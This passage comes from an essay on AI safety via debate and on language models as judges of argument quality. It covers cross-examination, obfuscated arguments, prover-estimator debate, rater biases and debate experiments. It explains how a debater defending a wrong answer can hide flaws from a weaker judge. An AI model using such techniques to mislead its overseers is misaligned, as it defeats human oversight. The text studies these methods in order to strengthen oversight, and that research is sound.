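They found that more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. This is useful because consistency can be measured immediately, before the real outcomes are known. But it is a correlation among forecasters that were trying to be accurate. A forecaster that gave each team a 50% chance in every final would pass the ticket test without knowing anything about football. A developer who trained a model only to pass the test would have no reason to expect it to learn anything more than how to pass.

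### Cross-examination

In a debate, the opponent can look for contradictions by asking questions. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes experiments from 2020 in which people played the debaters and the judges, often on physics questions. Debaters defending the wrong answer made vague statements early on and later claimed to have meant whatever suited the part of the argument under discussion.

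For debates between models, Barnes and Christiano's remedy is to save a copy of the debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later question this copy, which doesn't know which part of the argument the debate has moved on to. A debater defending a wrong answer must either settle every detail in advance, which lets the opponent go straight to the flaw, or improvise and risk contradicting itself.

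In the Monty Hall debate, an opponent could ask a saved copy of the mistaken debater how often the contestant's first pick is right. A copy that doesn't know why the question matters may well answer "one time in three". The opponent can then quote this next to the claim that staying wins half the time. The judge doesn't have to understand probability to see that the two answers contradict each other.

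### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Cross-examination works if the debater is hiding something. Barnes and Christiano found that it fails against what they call *obfuscated arguments*. These are long arguments with a wrong conclusion in which a few steps are false, but neither debater knows which ones.

The simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding its prime factors is far beyond known methods on ordinary computers. Suppose the debater on the wrong side says that it is prime because it has no prime factor below a certain size and none above it. His opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to say which one, she would have to know roughly where the factors are. The debater can keep splitting each range into smaller ones, and she will have the same problem each time.

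He can also make the same complaint about her argument, which rests on a long proof that the test works. He can say that the proof must contain a mistake, though he doesn't know where. The judge then hears two long arguments, and each debater says the other's has a flaw but can't locate it.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a judge, who could learn that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. Failing to find a mistake in the proof is evidence that there isn't one, whereas failing to find the factors is no surprise. They were more worried by the physics questions they had been studying, because they could build obfuscated arguments for all of them and the judge had no such clue. To build one, a debater chooses a substantial subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong.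 He argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then does the same for the subclaim, and so on. After many rounds, he is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

Correct arguments can be just as long. One honest argument had around 30 claims when less than half of it was written out, and the widest disagreement on any final claim was between about 100% and 96%. Few judges could tell by reading a step whether it has a 99% or a 96% chance of being right, but the difference compounds over a long argument. The chance that 30 independent steps are all right is 74% if each has a 99% chance, and 29% if each has a 96% chance.

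An obfuscated argument can do well on all the criteria discussed so far. Each step may seem acceptable, relevant and sufficient for the next, and the claims need not contradict one another. Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, ten random checks will find the flaw only 1% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is short enough for someone to find any flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws don't undermine it.

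### Prover-estimator debate

Debaters often can't write out every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of a computation that a human can check may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even if the system's own version is short. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, therefore changed the opponent's task. One debater, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find the flaw. The prover then picks one of these estimates and says whether it is too high or too low.

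A simplified version with one round shows why this helps. Suppose a prover claims that RSA-2048 is prime. It divides the possible sizes of the smallest factor into four ranges and makes a subclaim for each range that the factor isn't there. The estimator knows that one subclaim is false but not which, so it gives each a 75% chance of being true. It can still be certain that they aren't all true.

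The prover must now bet against one of the estimates. If it bets that 75% is too low and the subclaim is true, it gains 0.25, the difference between 1 and 0.75. If the subclaim is false, it loses 0.75. A prover that can't locate the factor will gain 0.25 three times out of four and lose 0.75 the fourth time, so on average it gains nothing. In the earlier form of debate, the prover was protected by not knowing where the flaw was, but now it can't win without knowing.

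In the full protocol, the prover splits the subclaim it picked into smaller ones, and the estimator gives a probability for each. The prover earns a reward if the new estimates don't fit the previous one and the prover correctly predicted the direction of the error. Each round therefore checks the estimator's consistency. In the last round, a human judges a question small enough to answer directly.

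Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a prover with the correct answer can win against any estimator in this protocol, if the prover can break its argument down in a suitable way. They also prove that for any prover, there is an estimator that uses only moderately more computation and keeps the prover's average reward low if the prover often gives wrong answers. The second result holds even for obfuscated arguments.

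A breakdown is suitable only if the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and the argument is *stable*, which means that small doubts about the subclaims cause only limited doubt about the conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is.

Suppose two thirds of the published studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the probability of this is at most 4%, so ρ is 4. A proof with 100 necessary steps is much more fragile. If exactly one step is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, then each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong but the proof certainly fails,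 so ρ is 100.

Fragile arguments make the protocol impractical because the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ<sup>d</sup>, where d is the number of rounds. Five rounds would require about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and 10 billion if ρ is 100. The number of subclaims per round must also be small, because each additional subclaim multiplies the bound on the estimator's computation by more than eight.

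If a correct argument has no stable breakdown, the protocol rejects it along with the obfuscated ones. This is safer than accepting an obfuscated argument, but it could exclude much of mathematics, where one wrong step can invalidate a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having software check mathematical steps and reserving debate for claims that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

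The proof establishes that a suitable estimator exists, but its procedure for constructing one needs the correct answers, so nobody could run it. Training would have to find the estimator some other way, and the paper reports no experiments with language models. The guarantees concern average rewards over many questions and do not ensure a correct verdict in any particular debate. In an earlier preprint, the definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

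Finally, the theorem assumes that the human's answer in the last round is correct, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the unsolved problems. If the last question were whether two closed doors must be equally likely to hide a car, many of the people who wrote to *Parade* would have wrongly answered yes.

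## Language models as raters of arguments

Rating arguments by hand is slow. For the 2017 corpus, three experts each gave fifteen scores to each of 320 short texts, but agreed only moderately. Language models do the same work faster and more cheaply, so researchers have tried them as raters. Both people and models can score each argument separately or compare two arguments and pick the better one.

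### Single scores and pairs

Scoring a hundred arguments individually takes a hundred judgments, while comparing every pair takes 4,950. But raters use scoring scales differently. If a strict teacher's 3 means the same as a lenient teacher's 4, the two teachers will seem to disagree about essays they rank identically. Comparing pairs avoids this problem and can also separate arguments that tie on a coarse scale, such as the two about water bottles that both got a 3.

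However, a comparison doesn't show whether either argument is good. White's lawyer could argue that his client is innocent because he is a Libra, or because he has a nice smile, and one of these arguments might win the comparison even though both are worthless.

The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns comparisons into scores. It gives each argument a strength. If two arguments have strengths a and b, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

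e<sup>a</sup> / (e<sup>a</sup> + e<sup>b</sup>)

The odds in favour of the first argument are e<sup>a−b</sup>, so they depend only on the difference between the two strengths. Each argument wins half the time if the strengths are equal. If they differ by ln 3, or about 1.1, the odds are 3 to 1 and the stronger argument wins 75% of the time.

Suppose A beats B in 75% of comparisons and B beats C in 75%. Both gaps in strength are ln 3, so the gap between A and C is 2 ln 3, or ln 9. The model predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. A program can therefore estimate every strength from a fraction of the pairs, by finding the strengths that make the raters' choices most probable.

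The prediction fails when preferences are circular. A reader might prefer A to B for its evidence, B to C for its clarity and C to A for its brevity, and no set of strengths fits all three choices. The strengths also reflect only raters' choices. If three quarters of readers prefer the argument that the odds in the Monty Hall problem are even, its strength will be ln 3 higher than that of the correct argument.

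### Repeatable scores

In 2024 Mirzakhmedova and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, both long since superseded, score the 2017 arguments on all fifteen dimensions. They repeated every prompt at least three times and treated the runs as separate raters. Agreement between the runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was at least 0.98 for PaLM 2 when it gave only a score, and between 0.73 and 0.78 for GPT-3.5, compared with 0.40 among the human experts.

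The models were therefore more *reliable* than the experts, meaning that their ratings agreed more closely with one another. This does not show that their ratings were *valid*, meaning that they measured what they were supposed to measure. For example, a program that rated arguments by word count would give the same ratings every time without measuring quality.

To test validity, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues compared the models with people, using only arguments that all the experts, or all the students, had scored the same. For PaLM 2, alpha reached 0.71 on appropriateness and global relevance. *ConQRet* (Dhole, Shu and Agichtein, 2024) reports much lower agreement with experts on overall quality, at 0.29 for PaLM 2 and 0.02 for GPT-3.5. On local sufficiency, GPT-3.5 got −0.40, so it tended to score arguments the opposite way from the experts. These figures probably overstate how well the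 models agree with people, because arguments with unanimous scores are likely to be easier to rate.

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues also recommended adding model ratings to human ones because this raised alpha, but the increase seems to come from runs of the model agreeing with each other. Adding one run of PaLM 2 to the three experts lowered alpha from 0.40 to 0.37, so the model agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with one another. Alpha rose to 0.50 only after five runs. By then, many pairs of raters were two runs of PaLM 2, which almost always agreed, and five copies of the word counter could raise alpha in the same way.

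Dhole and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o. They asked for all fifteen scores at once, varied the order in which the prompt listed the dimensions, and averaged the results over three orders. Alpha with the experts was 0.48 for overall quality, 0.57 for local sufficiency and 0.53 for global sufficiency, compared with 0.43, 0.18 and −0.17 for the averaged ratings of the 2017 crowd. GPT-4o agreed with the experts more closely than the crowd did, especially on sufficiency, but its training data may have included the experts' scores, which had been public for seven years. The order of the dimensions also mattered more than it should. For GPT-3.5, averaging over three orders raised alpha for overall quality from 0.16 to 0.35.

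### Twelve models and 13,952 pairs

In a larger study, *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) used pairs of arguments from the Webis corpus, which contains 1,271 arguments on 20 topics. Crowd workers had made 13,952 comparisons of these arguments on logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. The comparisons cover roughly a third of the possible pairs within topics, and each argument appears in about 22 of them on average.

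The researchers tested 12 open-weight models with 7 to 104 billion parameters. For each pair of arguments, a model answered "A", "B" or "Tie". One version of the prompt asked only which argument was stronger on the dimension in question. Another added three examples of human comparisons, and a third told the model to think first about the sub-dimensions, such as whether the premises were acceptable. They ran every comparison three times and took the majority answer. They then fitted one Bradley-Terry model to the human choices and another to the model's choices, counting a tie as a win for each side, and checked how well the two sets of strengths matched.

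Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, with the three examples in its prompt, did best. Its strength scores for the arguments correlated with the human ones at 0.47, and Qwen2.5 72B did nearly as well. On individual pairs, Llama matched the crowd worker's answer 53% of the time, compared with 36% for random guessing and about 47% for always answering "A".

Ocampo and colleagues describe the agreement between the model and the crowd as moderate, based on a Cohen's kappa of 0.493. Kappa corrects for chance, so it should be about zero for a rater who guesses. But they report 0.286 for random guessing and more than 0.4 for always answering "A", so their figure can't be an ordinary kappa. The crowd chose A about 47% of the time and B about 40%, and the other 13% were ties. If the model's answers had the same mix, the two would agree on about 40% of pairs by chance. Since they actually agreed on 53%, kappa would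 be about (0.53 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or 0.2.

The correlation of 0.47 is better evidence that the model had picked up something about quality, because always answering "A" produced a correlation of only 0.10. It may even understate how good the model was. Unreliable human ratings lower the correlation that any rater can achieve, and the standard formula for this is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R<sub>human</sub> × R<sub>model</sub>)

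where each R is a reliability between 0 and 1. If the human strengths had a reliability of 0.5 and the model's a reliability of 1, an observed 0.47 would imply a true correlation of about 0.66. Nobody can calculate the real figure, because only one crowd worker judged each pair and there is no second opinion to compare.

This also makes another result hard to interpret. The strengths from Llama 70B and Qwen 72B correlated with each other at over 0.8, far more than either set correlated with the strengths from human choices. The two models may share preferences that people lack, or both sets of strengths may reflect quality while the crowd's choices are noisy. Having a second crowd worker judge each pair would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

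Llama's agreement with the crowd was almost identical for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. Ocampo and colleagues conclude that no dimension was harder to rate than the others. But the figures would be the same if the model had formed one general impression of each pair and used it to answer all three questions, as the crowd workers who rated GAQCorpus seem to have done.

A model could label pairs consistently and still disagree with people. With the simplest prompt, Mistral 7B gave every pair the same label in all three runs, but its labels matched the crowd's only 27% of the time, less often than random guessing would. It probably labeled too many pairs as ties, since its argument strengths still correlated with the human ones at 0.23. Other models were less consistent. The worst, Mistral 22B, gave the same label in all three runs for only 35% of pairs when its prompt included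 examples. The study's main figure for inconsistency, at most 7.75% of cases, is much lower because it counts only the pairs that got three different labels.

### Debate speeches and simulated readers

The Webis arguments are mostly a few sentences long, whereas a debater may speak for several minutes. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 631 opening speeches averaging 614 words. IBM had collected the speeches to evaluate Project Debater, a system it built to debate people. Expert human debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and the rest came from Project Debater and other automatic systems, including one that used GPT-2. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech, so the average human score is much steadier than one crowd worker's choice.

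The best models agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other, and Qwen2.5 72B did slightly better than that. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did poorly, but size and general ability did not guarantee good results. OpenAI's o3, one of the most advanced models at the time, also underperformed.

The stronger models ranked speeches much as people did but used the scale differently. Qwen 72B gave the human debaters' speeches an average of about 4, as people did, but gave the GPT-2 speeches about 1.5, almost two points lower than people did. This difference matters when a developer sets a minimum passing score, but not when they only need to pick the better of two speeches.

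Sternlicht and colleagues also averaged the ratings of several models, which helped a little with weak models but had no effect with strong ones. This would be expected if the strong models mostly make the same mistakes, because averaging cancels only errors that differ.

Jin, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-persona Framework for Argument Quality Assessment*, instead draw varied perspectives from a single model. Their method, MPAQ, has the model invent personas to suit the argument. For a ban on water bottles, these might be a hiker, a shopkeeper and a parent whose tap water tastes of chlorine. The model then reasons about the argument from each persona's perspective. It scores the argument by choosing a whole number and then refining it to a decimal. MPAQ outperformed earlier methods on two IBM datasets, of about 30,000 and about 5,300 arguments.

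The method responds to the perspectivists' complaint that a single score hides the differences between readers. But it can represent those differences only as well as the model can simulate them. If the model makes the Monty Hall error of treating the two closed doors as equally likely to hide the car, its hiker and shopkeeper personas will probably make it too. A good test would compare the spread of the personas' scores with the spread of scores from real hikers and shopkeepers, because a more accurate average doesn't show that the spreads match.

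### Replies rated on Grice's maxims

Language models now write many of the arguments that need rating. Touché, an annual competition for argumentation software, included a *retrieval-augmented debate* task in 2025. A simulated user made a claim, and the competing system searched a collection of arguments for relevant material and wrote a reply. Each system debated 100 topics, with five turns per topic.

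The organisers rated replies on four maxims from the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed in 1975 that people in a conversation expect each other to cooperate. A speaker who follows the maxims gives enough information but no more than necessary (Quantity), says only what is true and what she has evidence for (Quality), keeps to the point (Relation) and speaks clearly (Manner). Grice's Quality is much narrower than argument quality. It is close to acceptability but also requires truth.

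In a second part of the task, systems rated the replies. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (Miyaguchi and Johnston, 2026) analyses how six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI performed, most of them released in spring 2025. The table shows how often replies passed a maxim according to the official labels, both among all replies and among those a model had approved. The figures for all replies come from a baseline that apparently approved every reply.

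| Maxim | What it asks of a reply | All replies | Replies a model approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Enough information, but no more | 57% | 43–59% |
| Quality | True and supported by evidence | 24% | 15–18% |
| Relation | Relevant to the exchange | 78% | 81–85% |
| Manner | Clear and orderly | 52% | 51–52% |

A model's approval slightly raised the probability that the official label was a pass on Relation and barely changed it on Manner. On Quality, approval made a pass less likely, with a likelihood ratio between 0.6 and 0.7. The baseline scored 0.67 on the competition's overall measure, ahead of all six models, the best of which scored 0.64.

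The raters still agreed strongly with each other. Averaged across the four maxims, scores from Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 correlated at 0.84, and scores from GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o at 0.77. Models from different companies also agreed closely on every maxim but Manner. Miyaguchi and Johnston tried a statistical method that estimates each rater's accuracy from its agreement with the others and gives the accurate raters more weight. It ranked the competing systems in the same order as the plain average. Because the method infers accuracy from agreement, six models with the same mistaken preference would all look accurate.

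In one exchange, the simulated user argued that photographs from space prove the Earth is not flat, and the system was supposed to argue back. Instead it agreed, and added that navigation and the stars also show that the Earth is round. The official annotators failed this reply on all four maxims because it took the user's side, but all six models passed it on all four.

This example also raises a doubt about the labels. The reply didn't do its job, but it was true, and one of the arguments the system had retrieved said much the same. Failing it on Quality seems harsh. The organisers also passed every reply from their own simple system on Quality, but only 2% of the replies that GPT-4o wrote. It is hard to believe that 98% of GPT-4o's replies were false, so the label may depend more on whether a reply visibly rests on the retrieved arguments. (Miyaguchi and Johnston had told their systems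 to use the evidence but to leave out specific citations, which can't have helped.)

The official labels therefore need validating too. The competition still shows that agreement among the models did not predict agreement with the organizers. Miyaguchi and Johnston recommend splitting Quality into factual accuracy, support from evidence, sound reasoning and usefulness in the debate, which would at least clarify what the models and the annotators disagreed about.

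### Relevance and grounding in ConQRet

Dhole and colleagues separated some of these questions in 2024. An argument is *grounded* if the documents it draws on support its claims. Their benchmark, ConQRet, uses 98 controversial questions from the website ProCon.org, with human-written arguments on both sides and about 6,500 web pages, most of which the writers had cited. Researchers can use it to damage the evidence or the argument by a known amount and test whether a rater detects the damage.

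To test the relevance ratings, the researchers replaced a growing share of the retrieved documents with random ones, which lowered the true proportion of relevant documents from 51% to 4%. When GPT-4o rated each document separately, its estimate fell similarly, from 55% to 6%. A prompt that asked for one relevance score for the whole collection did much worse. The score was 0.92 with no replacements and 0.91 with half the documents replaced.

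To test for grounding, Dhole and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite some sentences to contradict the sources. One original passage mentioned at least six deaths from a challenge on TikTok, and the altered version said that the platform's challenges had caused no deaths. The arguments averaged 32 sentences, and raters could usually tell an intact one from one with 5 or 20 altered sentences. When they tested smaller differences in the number of altered sentences and mixed in irrelevant documents, the scores no longer reliably tracked that number. The researchers conclude that models can judge whether evidence is relevant, but can't reliably judge whether an argument is grounded in that evidence or how good the argument is overall.

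The relevance test was the easier of the two. A rater can reject a random document about vaccines in a debate about school uniforms without following the reasoning. To check grounding, a rater has to find the passage a sentence relies on and compare the two. Newer models are probably better at this than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Dhole and colleagues used, but the Touché results, from models about a year newer, show the same gap between relevance and support. This gap matters for debate because a single false sentence can decide the question, such as the claim in the Monty Hall debate that the two closed doors are equally likely.

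### Order, length and self-preference

Sternlicht and colleagues cite earlier studies that found some models rate an argument more favourably because of where it appears in the prompt, because it is longer, or because they wrote it themselves.

The Bradley-Terry model can represent a rater's preference for one position. Suppose the rater adds ln 3 to the strength of whichever argument comes first. If two arguments are equally good, the first will then win 75% of the time. This produces many *order flips*, in which the rater's preference changes when the same two arguments swap places.

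Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. In the study by Ocampo and colleagues, Olmo2 7B and Mistral 22B chose B unusually often, whatever the prompt or dimension. Olmo2 7B gave identical answers in all three runs, yet its argument-strength scores were almost unrelated to the human scores.

The usual remedy for position bias is to show each pair in both orders. Suppose argument X is stronger than Y by ln 3 in log-odds, and coming first adds another ln 3. X then wins 90% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average is 70%, whereas an unbiased rater would choose X 75% of the time. Averaging the win rates therefore removes the advantage of coming first but slightly understates the difference in strength. Averaging the log-odds recovers the difference exactly, because the average of ln 9 and ln 1 is ln 3.

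Bias towards length is harder to remove, because changing the order of the arguments doesn't affect it. A researcher could estimate how much each additional word adds to an argument's rated strength and subtract that amount, but this would penalise arguments that are longer because they answer objections. Researchers could test a model for the bias directly, as they also need to do with human raters, by padding arguments without adding reasons and checking whether the ratings rise.

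Measuring a model's *self-preference* requires a comparison with human judgments, because the model may prefer its own arguments partly because they are better. Suppose people prefer a model's arguments to a rival's 60% of the time, and the model prefers its own 80% of the time. The odds in favour of the model's arguments are 1.5 to 1 when people judge and 4 to 1 when the model judges, or about 2.7 times as high.

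Sternlicht and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches, two for each topic. Their five best raters all scored these above the speeches by expert human debaters. Models' preference for their own writing can't fully explain this result, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B agreed and neither had written the speeches. Length is also unlikely to explain it, since the researchers limited the new speeches to 600 words, close to the dataset's average.

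Llama may have rated GPT-4.1's speeches above the human experts' because both models favor tidy writing. The human speeches were transcripts of people talking, while GPT-4.1 wrote in paragraphs, with an introduction, three arguments and a summary. In its written explanations, Llama praised GPT-4.1's speeches as the clearest and most coherent. GPT-4.1 may also have argued better than the experts, but no people rated its speeches, so the experiment can't show whether it did.

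When two copies of one model debate, self-preference should matter less, because a judge running on the same model would favour both sides equally. The judge can still favour one debater because of the order or length of the arguments.

### From human-written to model-written arguments

Researchers have mostly validated model raters on arguments that people wrote. This is only limited evidence that the raters are reliable on arguments that models wrote, because the signs of a bad argument may differ in the two cases.

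If careless writing, such as misspellings or insults, often accompanies bad reasoning on a web forum, a rater that checked only for careless writing could agree fairly well with people's ratings there. However well it did on the forum, the same rater couldn't tell which of two fluent arguments by a current language model had a flaw in its reasoning.

The debate speeches provide some direct evidence that validation on human-written arguments may not carry over to machine-generated ones. In Sternlicht and colleagues' study, Qwen 72B's average scores closely matched those of human raters on speeches by people, but were almost two points lower on speeches by GPT-2. With a newer model's fluent speeches, the error could go the other way, and only human ratings of those speeches would reveal it.

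Good human ratings of model-written arguments may be hard to get. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, studied how far a model's decision in a legal case depends on who argues it. A judge should be open to persuasion, but shouldn't rule for one side just because it has the better advocate. They used fifteen cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which appeal judges had disagreed. Some models wrote arguments for each side, and others read the facts and the competing arguments and decided the case. Suttle and Lillis kept the facts fixed and swapped a weaker advocate for a stronger one to measure how much a model's decisions changed.

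Suttle and Lillis also compared the model judges' assessments of the arguments' strength with those of human experts. However, the experts may disagree with each other, because they were assessing arguments on questions that Suttle and Lillis deliberately picked to divide good lawyers. If two experts agree on only 60% of pairs, a model that matched the first expert perfectly would agree with the second only 60% of the time, so a low score against either expert would reveal little about the model.

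Experts would presumably agree more often about arguments in easier cases. If they disagree because their judgments are hasty or uncertain, having more experts judge each pair would also help, as having fifteen raters for each speech did. It would help less if they disagree about how to weigh precedent against fairness.

Researchers can also plant a flaw in an argument, as Dhole and colleagues did. For example, a researcher could take the correct argument in the Monty Hall problem and ask a model to rewrite it to defend the wrong answer, in the same style and at the same length. The reasoning in the second version must be worse, so a rater that prefers it has made a mistake, whether or not experts would agree with each other. The method works only where someone already knows the right answer. The test may also be too easy, since a debater trying to win has more reason to hide a flaw than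 a researcher who has planted one.

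## Whether the better argument belongs to the correct answer

A judge who picks whichever answer has the higher-rated argument relies on four premises:

- raters measure argument quality accurately;
- better arguments exist for the correct answer than for the wrong one;
- debaters find those arguments;
- correct answers keep their advantage when debaters are aiming for a high score.

Any one of these can fail by itself. In the Monty Hall problem, the argument for switching is better than the argument for staying, but a debater who doesn't realise that the host's knowledge matters won't find it. Even if he does, a rater who shares the common intuition may score it below the argument for even odds.

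Raters agree only moderately on how good an argument is, and training debaters to earn high scores may create further problems. Debates on questions with known answers mostly test the other two premises, that better arguments exist for correct answers and that debaters find them.

### How large the advantage must be

The correct answer doesn't need the better argument every time for ratings to be useful. Suppose a rater scores the arguments for both answers on many questions. The scores on each side follow a bell curve with the same spread, but the correct side's average is d standard deviations higher. If the two scores on a question are independent, the higher one belongs to the correct answer with probability

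Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a value from a standard bell curve is below x. The √2 is there because the difference between two independent scores varies √2 times as much as either score does.

Scores also contain noise, such as a rater's mood or a model's bias toward the argument shown first. If only half the variance in the scores reflects real quality, the scores are spread √2 times as widely as quality is, so d shrinks by the same factor, for example from 0.5 to about 0.35.

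| Correct side's advantage in real quality (d) | Higher score is right, no noise | Higher score is right, half the variance is noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 60% |
| 1 | 76% | 69% |
| 2 | 92% | 84% |

With an advantage of 0.5 and this much noise, the judge would pick the wrong answer on 40 out of 100 questions. If d were negative, she would do better to pick the lower-rated argument.

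The judge can do a little better when copies of the same model write both arguments. Anything that raises or lowers both scores together, such as a shared style or a dull topic, cancels out when she compares them. If the scores have correlation r, the probability becomes Φ(d/√(2(1 − r))). With no noise, an advantage of 0.5 gives 69% when the correlation is 0.5, compared with 64% when the scores are uncorrelated.

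### Lying and refuting a lie

The main reason to expect a positive d comes from the original debate proposal, *AI safety via debate*. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) base the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but they add that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question. Later papers often change "to lie" to "to lie convincingly".

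The claim is about what happens once an opponent has replied, so it could be true even if raters who saw only the opening arguments preferred the lie. Irving and his co-authors illustrate this with two debaters, Alice and Bob, who disagree about where someone should go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge would probably favour Bali after the opening statements, Alaska after Alice's reply and Bali again after Bob's, so a rating depends on how much of the debate the rater has read.

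For some questions, one can prove that the correct side has a winning argument. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are up to a billion, which the judge can't count. She must also state how many there are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these two counts is wrong too, and Bob points to it. They keep halving the range in dispute, and after about 30 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up to the count Alice gave before it, and test whether that one number is prime.

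Irving and colleagues generalise this to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge with modest computing power can get the right answer to any of these problems by listening to two debaters who play perfectly.

Perfect play is a strong assumption because Bob has to know which half of the range contains the error, and a debater facing an obfuscated argument doesn't know where the flaw is. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the claim about lying describes the limit of optimal debate, and real debaters may be far from that limit.

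Most disputes also have no such proof that the correct side can win. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) acknowledges that in some debates, misleading arguments may let a compelling lie defeat the correct answer. Sometimes the evidence itself supports the wrong answer, as it did in White's case, where the jury had good reason to think he was guilty. If all the evidence anyone could find makes an answer 90% likely, the better argument will be for the wrong answer in one such case out of ten, however skilled the debaters are.

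Irving and his co-authors ran one small experiment, on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each image, chosen by two debaters who disagreed about the digit. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. A debater could choose an unhelpful pixel but couldn't invent one, and the researchers point out that debate works only if debaters can't lie about the facts they reveal.

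### Debates about a hidden text

Early experiments with debates in ordinary language used a story in place of the image. In the first, one or two turns of debate between people did not make judges significantly more accurate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) describe a later study in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Only the debaters could read the whole story, and debate helped when they were skilled people but not when they were GPT-4. The stories presumably contained the same evidence for both, so GPT-4 seems to have been worse at finding or using it.

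The best-known positive result came a few months later, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Debaters argued for three rounds over questions with two possible answers, based on science-fiction stories that the judge couldn't read. A program checked their quotations against the story. The debaters were now long-outdated models such as GPT-4 Turbo, and the judges were people or models of the same generation.

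| What the judge had to go on | Model judge's accuracy | Human judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters were. In one method, a debater wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model that hadn't seen the story picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. As debaters became more persuasive, the advantage of arguing for the correct answer grew, which helped the judge. The same procedure made judges less accurate with consultants, who argue without an opponent, because consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones.

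They measured the correct side's advantage in Elo points, the units of chess ratings, which express the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale. A debater with a 100-point advantage wins 64% of the time, and one with a 200-point advantage wins 76%. The formula above gives the same probabilities for a d of 0.5 and a d of 1. If judges had only picked the higher-scoring argument, the model judge's 76% accuracy would correspond to an advantage of about one standard deviation.

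That is a large advantage, but the choice of questions favoured it. Khan and colleagues used only questions on which every earlier reader with unlimited time had picked the correct answer and called it unambiguous, so the stories must have contained strong evidence for the correct answers. The experiment is good evidence that debaters can find better arguments for the correct answer when they exist, but much weaker evidence about how often they do.

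### Debates in which the judge sees everything

Kenton and his co-authors tested debate on nine sets of questions, including ones about mathematics, logic, science and images. In some, the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge. In others, nothing was hidden, so the judge's only possible disadvantage was being less skilled. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were usually weaker models.

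Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in every set. However, consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. A harder test is whether a judge is more accurate with a debate than when answering alone. Debate improved accuracy over answering alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but with no hidden text the gains were small or absent. The researchers suspect this was partly because developers train models to answer questions directly, and models are less familiar with judging debates.

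Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to defend. The judge found the consultant equally convincing whether it had chosen correctly or not, so a convincing argument had a likelihood ratio of 1 and gave the judge no evidence about whether the choice was correct. The choice itself could still be informative, because a strong model usually picks the right answer.

When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, the judge followed the choice less often. Her accuracy fell slightly when the choice was right and rose a lot when it was wrong. The opponent's replies therefore helped the judge in a way that the quality of the first argument did not.

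*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looked more closely at when an opponent helps. The study used programming problems and visual logic puzzles whose solutions a computer can check. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution and defended it. Another, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, the judge received only the proposer's solution and defense.

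The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1. This measure averages the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
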